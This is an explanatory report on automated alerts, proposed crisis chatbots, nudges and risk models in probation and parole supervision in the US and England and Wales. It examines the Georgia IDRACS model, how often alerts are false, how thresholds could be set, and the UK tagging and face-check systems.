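# Automated Interventions in Probation and Parole: Alerts, De-escalation Chatbots, Nudges and Who Controls Them

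## Probation, parole and actions taken without an officer

People on community supervision live outside prison under conditions that a court or parole authority has set. Officials have traditionally checked those conditions through appointments, home visits and drug tests. Many agencies now also use software, some of which sends alerts, reminders or warnings before any official has looked at the case. Researchers have proposed that such software also talk to people in a crisis. How much it should do alone depends a good deal on what supervision involves and what can happen to someone who breaks its conditions.

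### Conditions, violations and revocation

In the United States, a judge can release a defendant under pretrial supervision while the case is pending, or sentence a convicted person to probation instead of prison. Parole follows early release from prison, either by a parole board's decision or under a statute. Similarly, courts in England and Wales impose community orders and suspended sentences (prison terms that the person serves only after reoffending or breaking the order), and prisoners released early spend the rest of the sentence "on licence". In this report, a "supervised person" is anyone living under conditions of release or sentence, and an "officer" is the official responsible for them, whether in probation, parole or pretrial services.

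Courts set the conditions for pretrial release and probation, and parole authorities set them for parole. For people on licence, the prison and probation service sets most conditions on the justice secretary's behalf, and the Parole Board sets them in the cases it decides. Typical conditions require a person to keep appointments, live at an agreed address, obey a curfew, stay away from a victim or a neighbourhood, and take drug tests. Breaking a condition without committing a new crime, even by missing one appointment, is a technical violation.

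At first, the officer largely decides what happens next, and can let the matter go, give a warning, ask for tighter conditions or report the breach. A report can lead to revocation, which ends the person's release and returns them to custody. In the United States, a judge or parole board makes that decision. The equivalent for someone on licence in England and Wales is recall, in which the prison and probation service returns the person to custody before any review.

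Most recalls involve no new charge. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026), there were 13,193 recalls between January and March 2026, 31% more than a year earlier. About 73% involved non-compliance, 38% a failure to keep in touch, and 22% a charge of further offending. These shares overlap because one recall can have several reasons.

The American system is much larger. *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026) reports that about 3,681,900 adults, or 1 in 73 adult residents, were under supervision at the end of 2024. About 3,030,500 were on probation and 663,800 on parole, with a small overlap. The count excludes people under pretrial supervision. Where agencies reported how supervision ended, 18% of exits from probation and 29% of exits from parole were to incarceration. Both percentages combine incarceration for new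 crimes and for technical violations, and the probation figure leaves out the 39% of exits whose type is missing.

England and Wales had 241,119 people on the probation caseload on 30 June 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* figures. Of these, 79,237 were still in prison preparing for release, which leaves roughly 162,000 in the community.

The American surveys count supervised people but not officers, so they give no national average for caseload per officer. For England and Wales, HM Prison and Probation Service (2026), in its workforce statistics for June, reported 5,465 full-time-equivalent probation officers and 5,924 probation services officers, a more junior grade. Dividing the whole caseload by the two grades together gives a rough average of 21 people each. An officer with a full set of cases probably has more, because the junior grade includes trainees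 and some staff spend their time on court reports. The Probation Service was also 1,935 qualified officers, or about a quarter, short of its target of 7,380.

The service has already responded by seeing some people less. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Community Performance Annual, update to March 2026*, since 28 April 2025 eligible low-risk people have had appointments with their officer only for the first 16 weeks. After that the contact stops, but the order or licence stays active and its other conditions don't change. A person can therefore still be recalled after they stop meeting the officer whose job is to notice that something is going wrong.

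### What an autonomous intervention is

An autonomous intervention is an action that a system takes toward or about a supervised person without a human approving that particular action. A human has always approved the system, and usually the rule behind the action too, but nobody has approved the specific message it sends to a specific person on a given night.

Alerts are the oldest kind of automated intervention. When a person wearing a GPS ankle tag enters a street that the court has put out of bounds, the monitoring software notifies the officer. The officer still decides how to respond, but the alert may already amount to an accusation. A chatbot would go further. If readings from a wristband suggested that someone was under severe stress, a program would open a chat on their phone and try to calm them down. This would be a form of de-escalation, which means talking with an angry, frightened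 or distressed person to reduce the danger of harm. The third kind is the nudge, a prompt that steers behaviour without forbidding anything or greatly changing incentives, such as a text message the day before an appointment.

A single app feature can produce both human-approved and autonomous interventions. CJTEC's *Smartphone Applications for Community Supervision*, a technology brief from a US consortium that tests criminal justice equipment, describes check-ins that an officer can schedule or demand on the spot, or that the software can prompt at random. The same on-screen request is human-approved if an officer sends it and autonomous if the software chooses when to send it.

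An intervention's trigger is whatever starts it, and different kinds of software can supply one. Some triggers are plain rules, such as a tag being inside an exclusion zone or a phone being away from home after curfew. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether it applied, but it can still misfire because the location reading was wrong or because somebody drew the zone across a bus route. Developers fit a learned model to records of past cases, and it uses many measurements to estimate, for example, the probability that a person will soon be rearrested. Its trigger may have no short explanation, so people have to judge it by counting how often it is right. A language model, the technology behind current chatbots, generates text from patterns in a huge body of writing. It more often carries out an intervention than triggers one, and nobody can read all its possible replies beforehand.

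Sellers and agencies call all three AI, sometimes within one product. *Specialized Smartphones Could Keep Released Persons on Track for Successful Reentry* (Green and Rigano, 2020) described a planned AI phone that would alert the supervision office when its user was in a crime hot spot. A learned model may well have drawn the hot spot, but the alert itself needs only a rule that triggers when the phone is inside that area. To learn how such a product fails, an agency has to ask about each part separately.

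### The 2020 proposal

In 2019, the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research agency of the US Department of Justice, asked researchers for AI tools for community supervision. *Tapping Into Artificial Intelligence* (NIJ, 2020) describes what the agency hoped for, including software that could act without an officer. GPS tracking already shows where a person is, and NIJ wanted AI to add how risky each place is for that particular person. The system would notify the officer and, depending on the nature of the risk, could also intervene "independently of any officer action", for example by encouraging the person to leave a risky location or take up a treatment exercise. NIJ did not specify which risks would qualify or who would decide.

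NIJ argued that officers had larger caseloads than before, with more people at high risk and in need of services, and that AI could be a "force multiplier". Hiring more officers might not solve the problem, since smaller caseloads do not automatically reduce reoffending; officers also need to know each person's triggers and act on them. NIJ's more distinctive argument was that the risk of someone breaking their conditions rises sharply in some situations, and an officer who sees them every few weeks will almost never be there when it does, but a phone or wristband might be. NIJ also expected software to reinforce treatment between sessions and to reach people who live far from services.

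Green and Rigano, writing for the same agency a few months earlier, gave another reason, arguing that people under supervision are more likely to change when they can follow their own progress and get encouragement like that from a fitness tracker. They also thought a dashboard could give low-risk people access to help without frequent contact with an officer.

The timing argument seems to me the strongest of these, and it doesn't depend on caseloads at all.

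The timing argument is the strongest of these because it holds for a caseload of any size. But it assumes that a system can recognise a dangerous moment and that a message sent then helps, and NIJ's article included no test of either assumption.

The workload argument is weaker. Kaeble found that the supervised population fell by 24% between 2014 and 2024 among agencies with comparable figures. Caseloads could still have grown if agencies lost officers faster, or the remaining people could have needed more attention, but the population figures alone don't support the argument. NIJ's most striking figure, that police rearrested 83.4% of a large group of released prisoners within nine years, describes people who left state prisons in 2005, whereas more than four in five supervised Americans are on probation and many of them have never been to prison.

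NIJ funded two projects that began in January 2020. One was a risk model for Georgia's Department of Community Supervision. The other was a phone-and-wearable system that Purdue University planned to test with 250 people in Tippecanoe County, Indiana.

### Why demand is growing

Prisons in England and Wales have run at 99% of capacity or more since early 2023, according to Pandian (2026) in *The UK's Sentencing Act Leaves the Door Open for Big Tech*, an opinion piece hostile to the government's plans. In response, ministers are building more prisons, but they have also moved a good deal of punishment into the community. Under the Sentencing Act 2026, a court must suspend a prison sentence of 12 months or less unless it finds exceptional circumstances or an exclusion applies, for instance because suspension would put a particular person at significant risk of harm. The rule applies to convictions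 from 22 March 2026. The Act also raises the longest sentence a court can suspend from two years to three.

The Act also adds other conditions that somebody has to check, such as the restriction zone, which requires a person to stay inside a given area and can last up to two years (Guildhall Chambers, *The Sentencing Act 2026*, 2026). Earlier release from prison began on 2 September 2026, starting with the shortest sentences, according to Mountford Chambers' timetable. In *Sentencing Act 2026*, the charity Clinks expects much more tagging alongside earlier release. The Ministry of Justice's *Sentencing Act ensuring punishment cuts crime gets Royal Assent* promised the "biggest ever expansion in tagging" and up to £700 million more for probation over three years.

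The Act creates a market for monitoring, because nobody can enforce a restriction zone without knowing where the person is. Pandian argues that each new condition in practice requires continuous data collection and automated alerts, but this is half right, because a tag can also just keep a record for an officer to read the next morning. A shortage of officers to read those records pushes agencies to let the system act at once, and the Act arrived when the service was a quarter short of its target for qualified officers. The caseload has not surged yet, and it fell from 258,332 in March to 241,119 in June, mostly among people already out of prison, though these figures are from before the September releases.

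American agencies adopted the same tools for different reasons. CJTEC attributes this mainly to the pandemic, when officers had to limit or stop in-person meetings, but also to cheap smartphones and the wish for something less stigmatising than an ankle bracelet.

People can delete a fitness app that irritates them, but a supervised person who deletes a check-in app required by their conditions may commit a technical violation. CJTEC notes that agencies can also impose an app as a sanction on people who have not complied. Participation is sometimes optional. Purdue planned to recruit only people willing to carry the devices, and Colorado lets people opt out of its court reminders. Errors also have worse consequences than in a consumer app. A wrong alert can lead to an officer's report and then to custody, and since 31 March 2026 most people recalled from a standard fixed-length sentence in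 England and Wales have faced 56 days in prison. Pandian cites a user of SmartLINK, an American app with face-scan check-ins, who lived in fear of rearrest for a technical violation. One man's account can't show how common this is, but the fear is reasonable given the rules. If an alert fails to fire, a victim may be harmed.

Simple alerts and reminders are already routine. Software that starts a conversation at a risky moment was still a proposal in NIJ's 2020 article.

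| Kind | Status at that date | Dated example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | In use | August 2020: GPS ankle tags, long established in the United States | National Institute of Justice |
| Alert | Piloted | May 2026: proximity monitoring in the UK | Pandian |
| Chatbot | Proposed | August 2020: a system that engages with a person and urges them to leave a risky place | National Institute of Justice |
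| Nudge | In use | 2022: Colorado's court text reminders, which began under a 2019 law, move from opt-in to opt-out | CJTEC |
| Nudge | Proposed | August 2020: encouragement and warnings that depend on a person's mood, stress or location | National Institute of Justice |

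## How a system decides that a person needs an intervention now

The timing argument for automation holds only if the system can recognise a dangerous moment. Suppose that at 11 pm a supervised man's wristband measures a pulse of 115 while his phone is one street away from his former partner's flat. Software first turns these signals into summary figures, such as how far his pulse is above his usual level at that hour. A rule or model combines the figures into an estimate of risk, and the software sends a message or an alert if the estimate is above a set threshold.

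Each step can go wrong, and later modelling cannot make up for a misleading reading at the start. The man may have just climbed four flights of stairs in the building where he works nights.

### The inputs and how they mislead

A GPS tag measures its own location to within several metres under open sky, and less accurately indoors or among tall buildings, which block and reflect satellite signals. Agencies treat the reading as the person's position. The National Institute of Justice modelled its plan for assessing risk by place on police forecasts of crime hot spots. But a hot-spot map shows crimes that police recorded in an area. Someone who rents a room there is in a hot spot every night, so their presence there doesn't indicate whether a particular night is worse than usual.

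Breath testers measure the alcohol in a person's breath at the time of the test. Ankle sensors measure alcohol vapour leaving through the skin, so their readings lag behind the drinking, often by an hour or more. Hand gel near the sensor can also raise them. A confirmed reading shows a breach if the person's conditions forbid alcohol. It is much weaker evidence of danger, because most people who drink on a given evening hurt nobody, and an argument may be over by the time the skin reading peaks.

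Phone check-ins record what people are willing to tell those who supervise them. Admitting to a craving may mean admitting to a violation, so the people in the most trouble have the most reason to answer "fine". A missed check-in is even harder to interpret, because the person may have relapsed, been working a night shift or had a flat battery.

Case records list a person's earlier arrests, drug tests, violations and jobs. Agencies treat these as evidence of how likely the person is to reoffend, but the records include only what an official noticed and wrote down, and they can be weeks old.

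### Reading stress from a wristband

A watch shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which varies with each pulse of blood. Software uses this to calculate the heart rate and the variation in time between beats, which tends to shrink under stress. Some wristbands also measure sweat. All of these measurements reflect arousal, the body's general readiness to act, and exercise, coffee, fever, a hot room or good news can also change them. A motion sensor can help rule out a run, but it can't be used to distinguish anger from fear. Arm movements also disturb the optical signal, so the reading may be least accurate during a fight.

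The National Institute of Justice suggested in 2020 that a wearable could monitor a person's stress and mood and alert the officer to a risky situation. The system would have to infer stress from the person's pulse, and then the risk of an offence from the stress. Developers often work on the first inference in a laboratory, where volunteers sit quietly and then give a speech or do timed arithmetic, so the researchers know when the stress began. They don't know this in daily life, so they usually ask wearers several times a day how stressed they feel and compare the answers with the detector's results.

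Those answers are an unreliable standard, so when a wristband's reading conflicts with its wearer's answer, either could be wrong. According to the Georgia Department of Community Supervision's undated *Research Agenda*, faulty memory and the wish to make a good impression distort self-reports of stress, which do not always match biological measures. The department was describing research on its own officers, who have less to lose from an honest answer than the people they supervise.

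The same research offers some field evidence on the second inference. A June 2026 study, summarised in the Georgia Department of Community Supervision's *Our Research*, tracked officers' daily patterns of cortisol, a stress hormone, and compared them with behaviour in more than 2,000 real supervision meetings. Officers whose patterns were disrupted were more likely to be strict and directive, and less likely to build a relationship with the client. So bodily stress is associated with how people treat each other at work. But this finding is an average over many meetings, and the study measured cortisol rather than pulse, and strictness rather than violence.

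Deciding to send an alert tonight requires much more direct evidence. Researchers would have to follow supervised people through ordinary life and count how often the wristband fired before a real crisis, how often it fired when there was none, and how often it missed one. Purdue planned a trial of a smartwatch system, but testing whether a whole system reduces reoffending can't by itself supply those three counts.

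### IDRACS, the Georgia risk model

The risk model that NIJ funded in Georgia, the Integrated Dynamic Risk Assessment for Community Supervision (IDRACS), uses case records and no data from wearables or GPS. RTI International, a research institute, built it with the state's Department of Community Supervision, whose officers each supervise about 110 people (Lattimore and Inkpen, 2024, *AI R&D to Support Community Supervision*).

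The team merged the department's files with state prison and arrest records. After exclusions, it had about 151,000 periods of felony probation or parole that began between 2016 and 2019, covering roughly 146,000 people. It used 70% of the data to fit the models, 10% to compare versions and 20% to test the result. The models predict a felony arrest, violent misdemeanour arrest or revocation, whichever comes first. About 39% of the group had one of these during the study.

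The team used 18 models, one for each combination of sex (men or women), time window (three in all) and kind of supervision: straight probation (no prison first), split probation (prison, then probation) or parole. Some inputs stay fixed, such as age at the start and arrests in the previous two or five years. Others change, including drug test results, violations, employment and whether the person has an active arrest warrant.

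Each model is a logistic regression, which multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results to a constant to get a total z, and converts it into a probability:

probability = e^z / (1 + e^z)

Here e is the constant 2.718. Each input multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. Take a man on straight probation whose estimated risk for the first 90 days is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One positive drug test multiplies those odds by 1.30, which raises his risk to about 13%. Having a job multiplies the original odds by 0.51, which lowers his risk to about 5%. An active warrant multiplies the original odds by 8.47, which raises his risk to about 48%.

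Lattimore and Inkpen measured accuracy by AUC, the area under a curve that compares correct and false positives at every threshold. It equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen person who had the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. With fixed inputs alone, models covering the whole study period scored between 0.63 and 0.72. Adding the changing inputs raised this to between 0.82 and 0.87. The final models, one for each window, did almost as well:

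| Window | People with the outcome | AUC | Outcomes that were felony probation or parole charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 6–13% | 0.73–0.81 | 25–41% |
| Rest of first year | 16–24% | 0.80–0.90 | 42–61% |
| After one year | 13–32% | 0.79–0.86 | 38–61% |

*Ranges across men and women and the three kinds of supervision. Source: Lattimore and Inkpen.*

These are good figures for a criminal justice model, but they probably overstate how well it would work from day to day. A warrant is often the first stage of the arrest that the model predicts. The researchers also took the changing inputs from the last day they observed each person in a window. That is around day 20 for a man arrested on day 20, but day 90 for a man with no arrest, who has had far longer to accumulate negative drug tests and changes of supervision level. Both of these lower the estimated risk in the first window.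 An officer comparing the two men on day 20 would not have the information recorded after that day.

The models stayed about as accurate when the team applied them to people who started supervision after July 2021. AUC for the first 90 days changed by less than 0.04 in every group.

NIJ had expected machine learning to find patterns more precisely than conventional statistics. Lattimore and Inkpen tried random forests and boosted trees, which combine many small decision rules, but rarely gained more than 0.02 in AUC. They kept logistic regression because people can see what drives a score. The programme's best-documented product is therefore a set of conventional equations, which I think counts in its favour.

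The team compared AUC for White and non-White people, 93–95% of whom were Black. Only one of 18 comparisons showed a significant difference, and it was based on two arrests among non-White women on parole. For men on split probation in the first 90 days, AUC was 0.82 for White people and 0.77 for non-White people. That gap would pass a conventional significance test but not the much stricter one the team used. The team chose the stricter test to avoid treating trivial gaps in large samples as findings, but this also makes real unfairness easier to miss.

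AUC measures how well the scores rank people within each group, so even equal AUCs would not show that the system wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. If one group has more recorded arrests and therefore higher scores overall, a single threshold will wrongly flag more of its members even when the ranking is equally good in both. To detect this, the team would have had to compare the two groups' false positives at the thresholds the department planned to use.

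IDRACS has been built and tested, but it is unclear whether anyone's supervision now depends on it. The 2024 report describes work to build the models into the Georgia Department of Community Supervision's case-management software, with the goal of deploying them in 2025. RTI International's *Integrated Dynamic Risk Assessment for Community Supervision (IDRACS)* describes that integration as successful and the tool as implemented. However, the department's undated research agenda lists IDRACS as an instrument "we are developing", though that page may be out of date.

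Even in full use, the score would mainly help set how closely an officer supervises someone. In six focus groups in late 2023, officers said they did not use the existing risk score to decide whom to deal with first. Most preferred the new tool's results on real cases, but they wanted to know why a person's level had changed so they could act on it.

### What arrest and violation records measure

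An arrest record doesn't show that the person committed the offence, and police make more arrests for the same behaviour where they patrol more heavily. Lattimore and Inkpen acknowledge both problems. They would have had trouble using convictions instead, because Georgia's conviction data arrive late and are more complete in some counties than in others.

People under supervision can be arrested for technical violations as well as for new crimes. After the first 90 days, felony probation or parole charges, which include these arrests, are the most common outcome in every group. A high score can therefore mean that a person is likely to hurt someone, or that they are likely to miss appointments and have an officer who reports it.

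Drug testing shows how an officer's opinion gets into the data. Georgia's officers test many people early on, but later they mostly test those they suspect. In the later windows, going 90 days without a test lowered the estimated odds of the outcome by 37% to 68% for men. The department had suggested this input because the lack of a test indicates that the officer saw no need for one. The input improves prediction, but it also makes the score partly reflect the officer's judgement, so the score can't serve as an independent check on that judgement.

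A record of mental health treatment in prison raised the odds for men on parole by 37–50%. A 2024 study by Powell and colleagues, summarised by the Georgia Department of Community Supervision, found that people with mental illness were more likely to have their supervision revoked, especially for technical violations. Yet the department, in its research agenda, calls mental illness an unreliable predictor of criminal behaviour. Perhaps the treatment record reflects difficulty complying with supervision more than danger to others. If so, a system that responds to a high score with stricter conditions will make things worse for the people it flags.

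The gang label is similarly ambiguous. At the Georgia Department of Community Supervision, known gang associates make up 9% of people under supervision and 18% of revocations. This difference could arise because they offend more or because officers watch them more closely.

A high risk score can also reinforce itself. It leads to more visits and tests, which uncover violations that nobody would have noticed in a person supervised by phone. Those violations raise the score again, and if developers later refit the model on the same records, the data will seem to confirm its earlier predictions.

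The IDRACS team tried to limit racial bias by including race when it fitted the models and leaving it out when it calculated scores. This reduces how much the other inputs act as proxies for race. But an arrest that should never have happened still counts in full, and Lattimore and Inkpen themselves call the technique imperfect.

A crisis detector would have the same problem if its developers used arrests to stand in for crises. The data would count an arrest over a missed appointment as a crisis but leave out a crisis that ended without an arrest, such as a night when a man's sister talked him into handing over his car keys.

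### From the next few months to tonight

A model like IDRACS helps an agency decide whom to supervise more closely. It is much less useful for deciding when to act, because most of its inputs, such as a person's age at the start of supervision, don't change from one day to the next.

The Georgia results show that a model can be much less accurate when applied to a different time scale. A model fitted to the whole study, up to four years, had an AUC of 0.61 when applied to the first 90 days of straight probation for men, against 0.80 for the model designed for that window. A system meant to predict a crisis tonight would have to work on a scale of hours and use different inputs. It would also need a dated list of past crises to learn from, which agencies don't keep in the way they keep arrest dates.

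An event on a given day is also far rarer than one within 90 days. About 12.7% of men on straight probation had the IDRACS outcome in their first 90 days, or about 1.4 per 1,000 each day if spread evenly.

### How many alerts would be correct

The share of alerts that are correct is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that a person has a crisis on a given day, s is the share of crises that the system detects, and f is the share of crisis-free person-days on which it sends an alert. The top line is the rate of correct alerts, and the bottom line is the rate of all alerts.

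Take an invented case of 1,000 people with one real crisis a day, so that p is 0.001. Suppose the system detects 90% of crises and fires on 2% of crisis-free person-days. It then produces 0.9 correct alerts a day and about 20 false ones (2% of 999). That makes 21 alerts, of which 4% are correct. A stricter threshold reduces the false alerts, but it also misses more crises:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
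|---|---|---|
| Crises detected | 90% | 60% |
| False positives per crisis-free person-day | 2% | 0.2% |
| Alerts per day | about 21 | about 2.6 |
| Correct alerts | 4% | 23% |
| Crises missed per year | about 37 | 146 |

Even with the stricter system, about three in four alerts are false. To detect 90% of crises with half its alerts correct, the system could raise only about one false alert per person every three years.

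Developers may also quote accuracy for each reading, which sounds far better. A watch that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If 5% of those checks trigger false alerts, each wearer will set off about 14 a day, and officers will soon stop reading the alerts.

One remedy is to monitor only people with high scores on a model like IDRACS. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 people account for half the crises. With the looser threshold, monitoring only those 100 would produce about 2.4 alerts a day, 18% of them correct. But it would detect only 45% of all crises, because half happen to people who aren't monitored. In this example, using the stricter threshold for everybody would detect more crises and a larger share of the alerts would be correct, but it would also mean putting wristbands on 900 more people.

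### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability that this person is in crisis now, F the cost of acting when there is no crisis, and M the cost of doing nothing when there is one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q)F, since it is a mistake only if there is no crisis. Doing nothing has an expected cost of qM. Acting is better when

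(1 − q)F < qM

and rearranging gives

q > F / (F + M)

The system should act when the probability of a crisis exceeds the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed crisis.

Suppose that missing a crisis does 100 units of harm. A needless supportive message is a small annoyance, say 1 unit, so its threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. A needless alert takes up an officer's time and may put the person under suspicion. If that harm is 20 units, the threshold is about 17%. A needless arrest can make somebody lose their job or home, and at 400 units the threshold is 80%. In the invented case, the looser system's alerts would on average justify sending a message and the stricter system's would justify alerting an officer, but both fall far short of the 80% needed for an arrest.

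The rule applies to each person's own probability, which can differ from these averages. In a batch of alerts that are 23% correct, some of the people flagged will have a probability well below 17%.

The rule also holds only if acting always prevents the harm. If a message works in only a share e of crises, acting saves eM instead of M, and the threshold becomes F / (F + eM). If the message works one time in ten, the threshold rises from 1% to 9%, and the looser system's 4% no longer justifies sending it. Even a message with a small F may therefore not be worth sending, and setting its threshold properly requires knowing how often it helps.

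The numbers used here for the harm of each error are invented. In practice, a false alarm mostly hurts the supervised person, while a missed crisis may hurt a victim and embarrass the agency, so it matters a great deal who chooses the numbers.

The probabilities have to be right as well. If a system estimates a 20% risk for each of 100 people, about 20 of them should turn out to be in crisis. A good AUC doesn't guarantee this, because AUC depends only on how the system ranks people, and halving every estimate would leave the ranking unchanged.

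Some estimates are also much less certain than others. IDRACS runs 1,000 versions of each model to produce a range around every score. Lattimore and Inkpen give the example of two people who both have a 70% risk, one with a range of 60–80% and the other 35–95%. If the only choice is whether to act, the cost rule gives the same result for both. But if an officer can phone first, the call is more useful for the second person because it is more likely to change the decision.

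## Automatic alerts to officers and victims

Suppose the man in the earlier example wears a GPS tag, and at 11 pm he enters his former partner's street, which his licence bars him from doing. The software can register this within minutes, but that protects nobody until someone who can act on it finds out. In England and Wales, the official responsible for him may not find out until the next morning.

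### From the tag to the officer

In evidence to a UK Parliament committee, the former justice secretary Alex Chalk recalled how curfew tags used to work when he was a barrister in the early 2000s. If the wearer left his address, an alert went off, the police came and arrested him, and he waited for his trial in custody.

The present route has more stages. According to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, the company Allied Universal supplies the tags and the monitoring system, and another company, Serco, fits the tags and runs a 24-hour monitoring centre. Staff at the centre have to review every alert. They send between 10% and 50% of alerts onward as a "breach pack" of documents and evidence. A police officer decides what to do if the person is on court bail, and a probation officer decides if the person is serving a community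 sentence or on licence.

Serco's contract counts violations in 24-hour periods that start at 7 am. The company must notify the official by 10 am after the period ends and send the breach pack by noon the day after that. For an event at 11 pm, the notice is due within 11 hours and the pack within 37. For an event just after 7 am, the limits are about 27 and 53 hours. Serco has lately been quicker than this, sending packs within 20 hours of the alert on average in February 2026. It must also respond faster for the "specials", a group of fewer than 100 people whom officials consider especially dangerous.

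After that there is hardly any time limit. Police forces have no target for responding to a breach, and probation has few.

| Step | Who or what can stop a false alert | Time allowed | What may stay on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag and server | A software rule, such as one that ignores a single stray reading | None stated | The reading |
| Monitoring centre | Staff who review the alert | 3–27 hours for the notice, 29–53 for the pack | The alert and any breach pack |
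| Police or probation | The officer who assesses the pack | No police target; probation officers get a prompt after five days without an outcome | A violation, with or without an outcome |
| Contact with the person | The officer, after hearing an explanation | Mostly undefined | The explanation, if the officer writes it down |
| Arrest or recall | A court, for bail; the prison and probation service, for recall | Depends on the case | The arrest and any time in custody |

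*Source for the time limits: National Audit Office.*

The record matters because later decisions draw on it. *Electronic Monitoring of Domestic Abuse Perpetrators on Licence* (Foster and Youle, 2026) distinguishes a violation, a confirmed alert of non-compliance, from a breach, a violation that leads to enforcement. But the National Audit Office found that only 20% to 27% of breach packs have any recorded outcome. For the rest, a new officer can't tell whether a colleague found the alert false, excused the behaviour or never reviewed it. Even an entry of "no further action" could mean a faulty tag or real non-compliance that an officer chose not to pursue. In a system like Georgia's, where violations feed the risk score, such an entry could later count against the person.

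Alerts from American phone apps can reach officers without passing through a monitoring centre. CJTEC describes apps that send data to a vendor's cloud platform, which shows alerts on the officer's dashboard. This saves time, but it also removes the staff who might have recognised a false alarm.

### What each kind of alert establishes

An alert reports what a sensor measured, which is often some way from what the officer wants to know.

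| Alert | What the system has detected | A harmless cause | Cost of a slow response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden zone | The tag's position is inside a boundary | GPS error; a bus route through the zone | High if a victim lives there |
| Curfew | The tag is not at home | A late shift; a weak signal | Usually low |
| Strap tampering | Something has cut, stretched or opened the strap | A hard knock; a worn strap | High, because later locations may be worthless |
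| Low battery | The charge is below a set level | The wearer forgot to charge it | Low until the tag goes dead |
| Alcohol | Alcohol in breath or at the skin | Hand gel near an ankle sensor | Depends on why the person must not drink |
| Failed face check | Two images differ too much | Bad light; an old photo | Usually low |
| Worrying answer | The person's own words | A joke; the wrong button | Depends on the answer |
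| Approach to a victim | Two devices are within a set distance | A chance meeting | Very high |

Tampering alerts deserve attention despite their false alarms, because a tag that someone has cut off and left at home will show him complying with his curfew until the battery runs out. Phones always have this weakness, since anyone can leave one at home. CJTEC describes two fixes: a wrist or ankle tether that raises an alert when it loses contact with the phone, and periodic identity checks, which are cheaper but show only who was holding the phone at the time of each check.

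These differences ought to affect how quickly officers respond. National Audit Office staff visiting a police force saw long gaps in the monitoring of high-risk offenders alongside short gaps and technical faults. The force often appeared to treat them all similarly.

### Face checks and worrying answers

In 2025 the Ministry of Justice announced a pilot in which people under supervision would record short videos on their own phones and answer questions about their recent behaviour, and AI would confirm their identity. Biometric Update's *New monitoring for UK offenders adds to growing police tech arsenal* (2025) lists the four pilot regions as the South West, the North West, the East of England, and Kent, Surrey and Sussex. In a statement quoted by the Law Gazette, the ministry promised that attempts to defeat the identity check or "concerning answers" would send an "instant red alert" to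 the Probation Service.

The Ministry of Justice's *Check-In with your probation officer (E-Supervision)*, a transparency record from September 2026, describes the service in use. The person submits a five-second video, and Amazon's Rekognition software compares a still from it with a photo on file and returns a pass or a fail. The service automatically notifies the officer of a possible mismatch. This is an autonomous intervention, but a mild one, because officers are supposed to review every check-in whatever the software finds, and a mismatch does not lock anybody out. The service is open to people in risk tiers D to G, but the record does not give the number of users, check-ins or mismatches.

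It gives no accuracy figures either. The entry for model performance is "N/A", although the ministry acknowledges that the software may work less well for some demographic groups and in poor light. If the software wrongly rejected a hypothetical 1% of check-ins, 10,000 check-ins would produce 100 needless notifications. The ministry doesn't report the software's errors to Amazon, so Amazon can't use them to improve it.

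There is no formal appeal, on the grounds that the tool makes no decision affecting access to the service. That seems too relaxed, because a failed face check suggests that someone else took the person's place, which is an accusation of cheating. The video would be the best defence, but the record is inconsistent about whether the ministry keeps it. According to one passage, the ministry stores both the video and the still image. According to another, it stores only the still, and Amazon deletes the video after processing.

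The record covers only the identity check, so it does not show whether a fixed rule, a model or the officer reading the form picks out worrying answers. The difference matters because a fixed rule might treat a figure of speech, such as "could kill for a drink", as a threat.

### Alerts when someone approaches a victim

An exclusion zone does not move with the victim when they go to work or visit friends. Proximity monitoring addresses this by linking the offender's tag to a device the victim carries. The system sends an alert when the tag comes within a set distance of that device, wherever the victim is.

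In March 2026 the Ministry of Justice promised £5 million for a pilot of proximity monitoring within this Parliament. Its announcement, *Government announces plans to tag thousands of extra offenders*, noted that Spain, the Netherlands and Australia already use the technology to different extents. Pandian wrote in May that proximity monitoring was in its pilot phase, but the National Audit Office reported in July that the pilot was still in early development and had no rollout date. The pilot therefore had no British results yet.

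Choosing the distance will be difficult. A radius of 500 metres gives six minutes' warning of a man walking at 5 km/h. If he drives at 50 km/h, it gives 36 seconds, and a tag that reports once a minute might miss his approach. A radius of 2 km gives 24 minutes' warning if he is on foot and nearly two and a half if he drives. But it covers 16 times the area, and in a small town it might include his home, his job and the only supermarket.

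Somebody must also receive the alert. The ministry says the technology will let probation know that an offender is near. That is little use at 11 pm unless someone with the power to send help is on duty. Alerting the victim directly gives her time to lock the door or leave, but every chance encounter will frighten her. Warning the offender might turn him back, but he would also learn that she is close.

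England and Wales already tag domestic abusers after prison under a scheme with curfews and fixed zones, which covered 2,700 people at the end of March 2026. Foster and Youle's evaluation found that staff who support victims valued the tag because it recorded where the offender was, so victims no longer had to prove a breach themselves. But these staff often felt uninformed about an offender's order and wanted to hear more about non-compliance. Probation officers sometimes received too little information about a breach, or received it too late to enforce the condition properly. A proximity device would speed up only the first stage of this process.

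### How many alerts are false

A review for the Ministry of Justice, which the National Audit Office cites, estimated the volume at between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. With about 28,700 people recorded as tagged in March 2026, that is roughly 18 to 105 alerts per wearer a year. Such a wide range suggests that the records are unreliable.

Software errors caused 3% to 10% of these alerts, or between 16,000 and 300,000 a year. This is a minimum for false alerts because it excludes cases in which the software worked but the event didn't matter, such as a bus breaking down ten minutes before curfew. Monitoring staff drop 50% to 90% of alerts before the breach-pack stage, but this is a high estimate of false alerts because some of those dropped may record real lapses. Nearly half of the recorded outcomes for breach packs were "no further action". None of these figures gives the positive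 predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct. To find it, someone would have to investigate a random sample of alerts.

The prison and probation service doesn't routinely measure how long officials take to respond to breaches or what share of them get any response. According to LBC's *Victims ‘put at risk’ by major delays in fitting electronic tags* (2026), probation inspectors looked at 180 monitored people and found that staff had raised and explored major violations in only 46% of the relevant cases.

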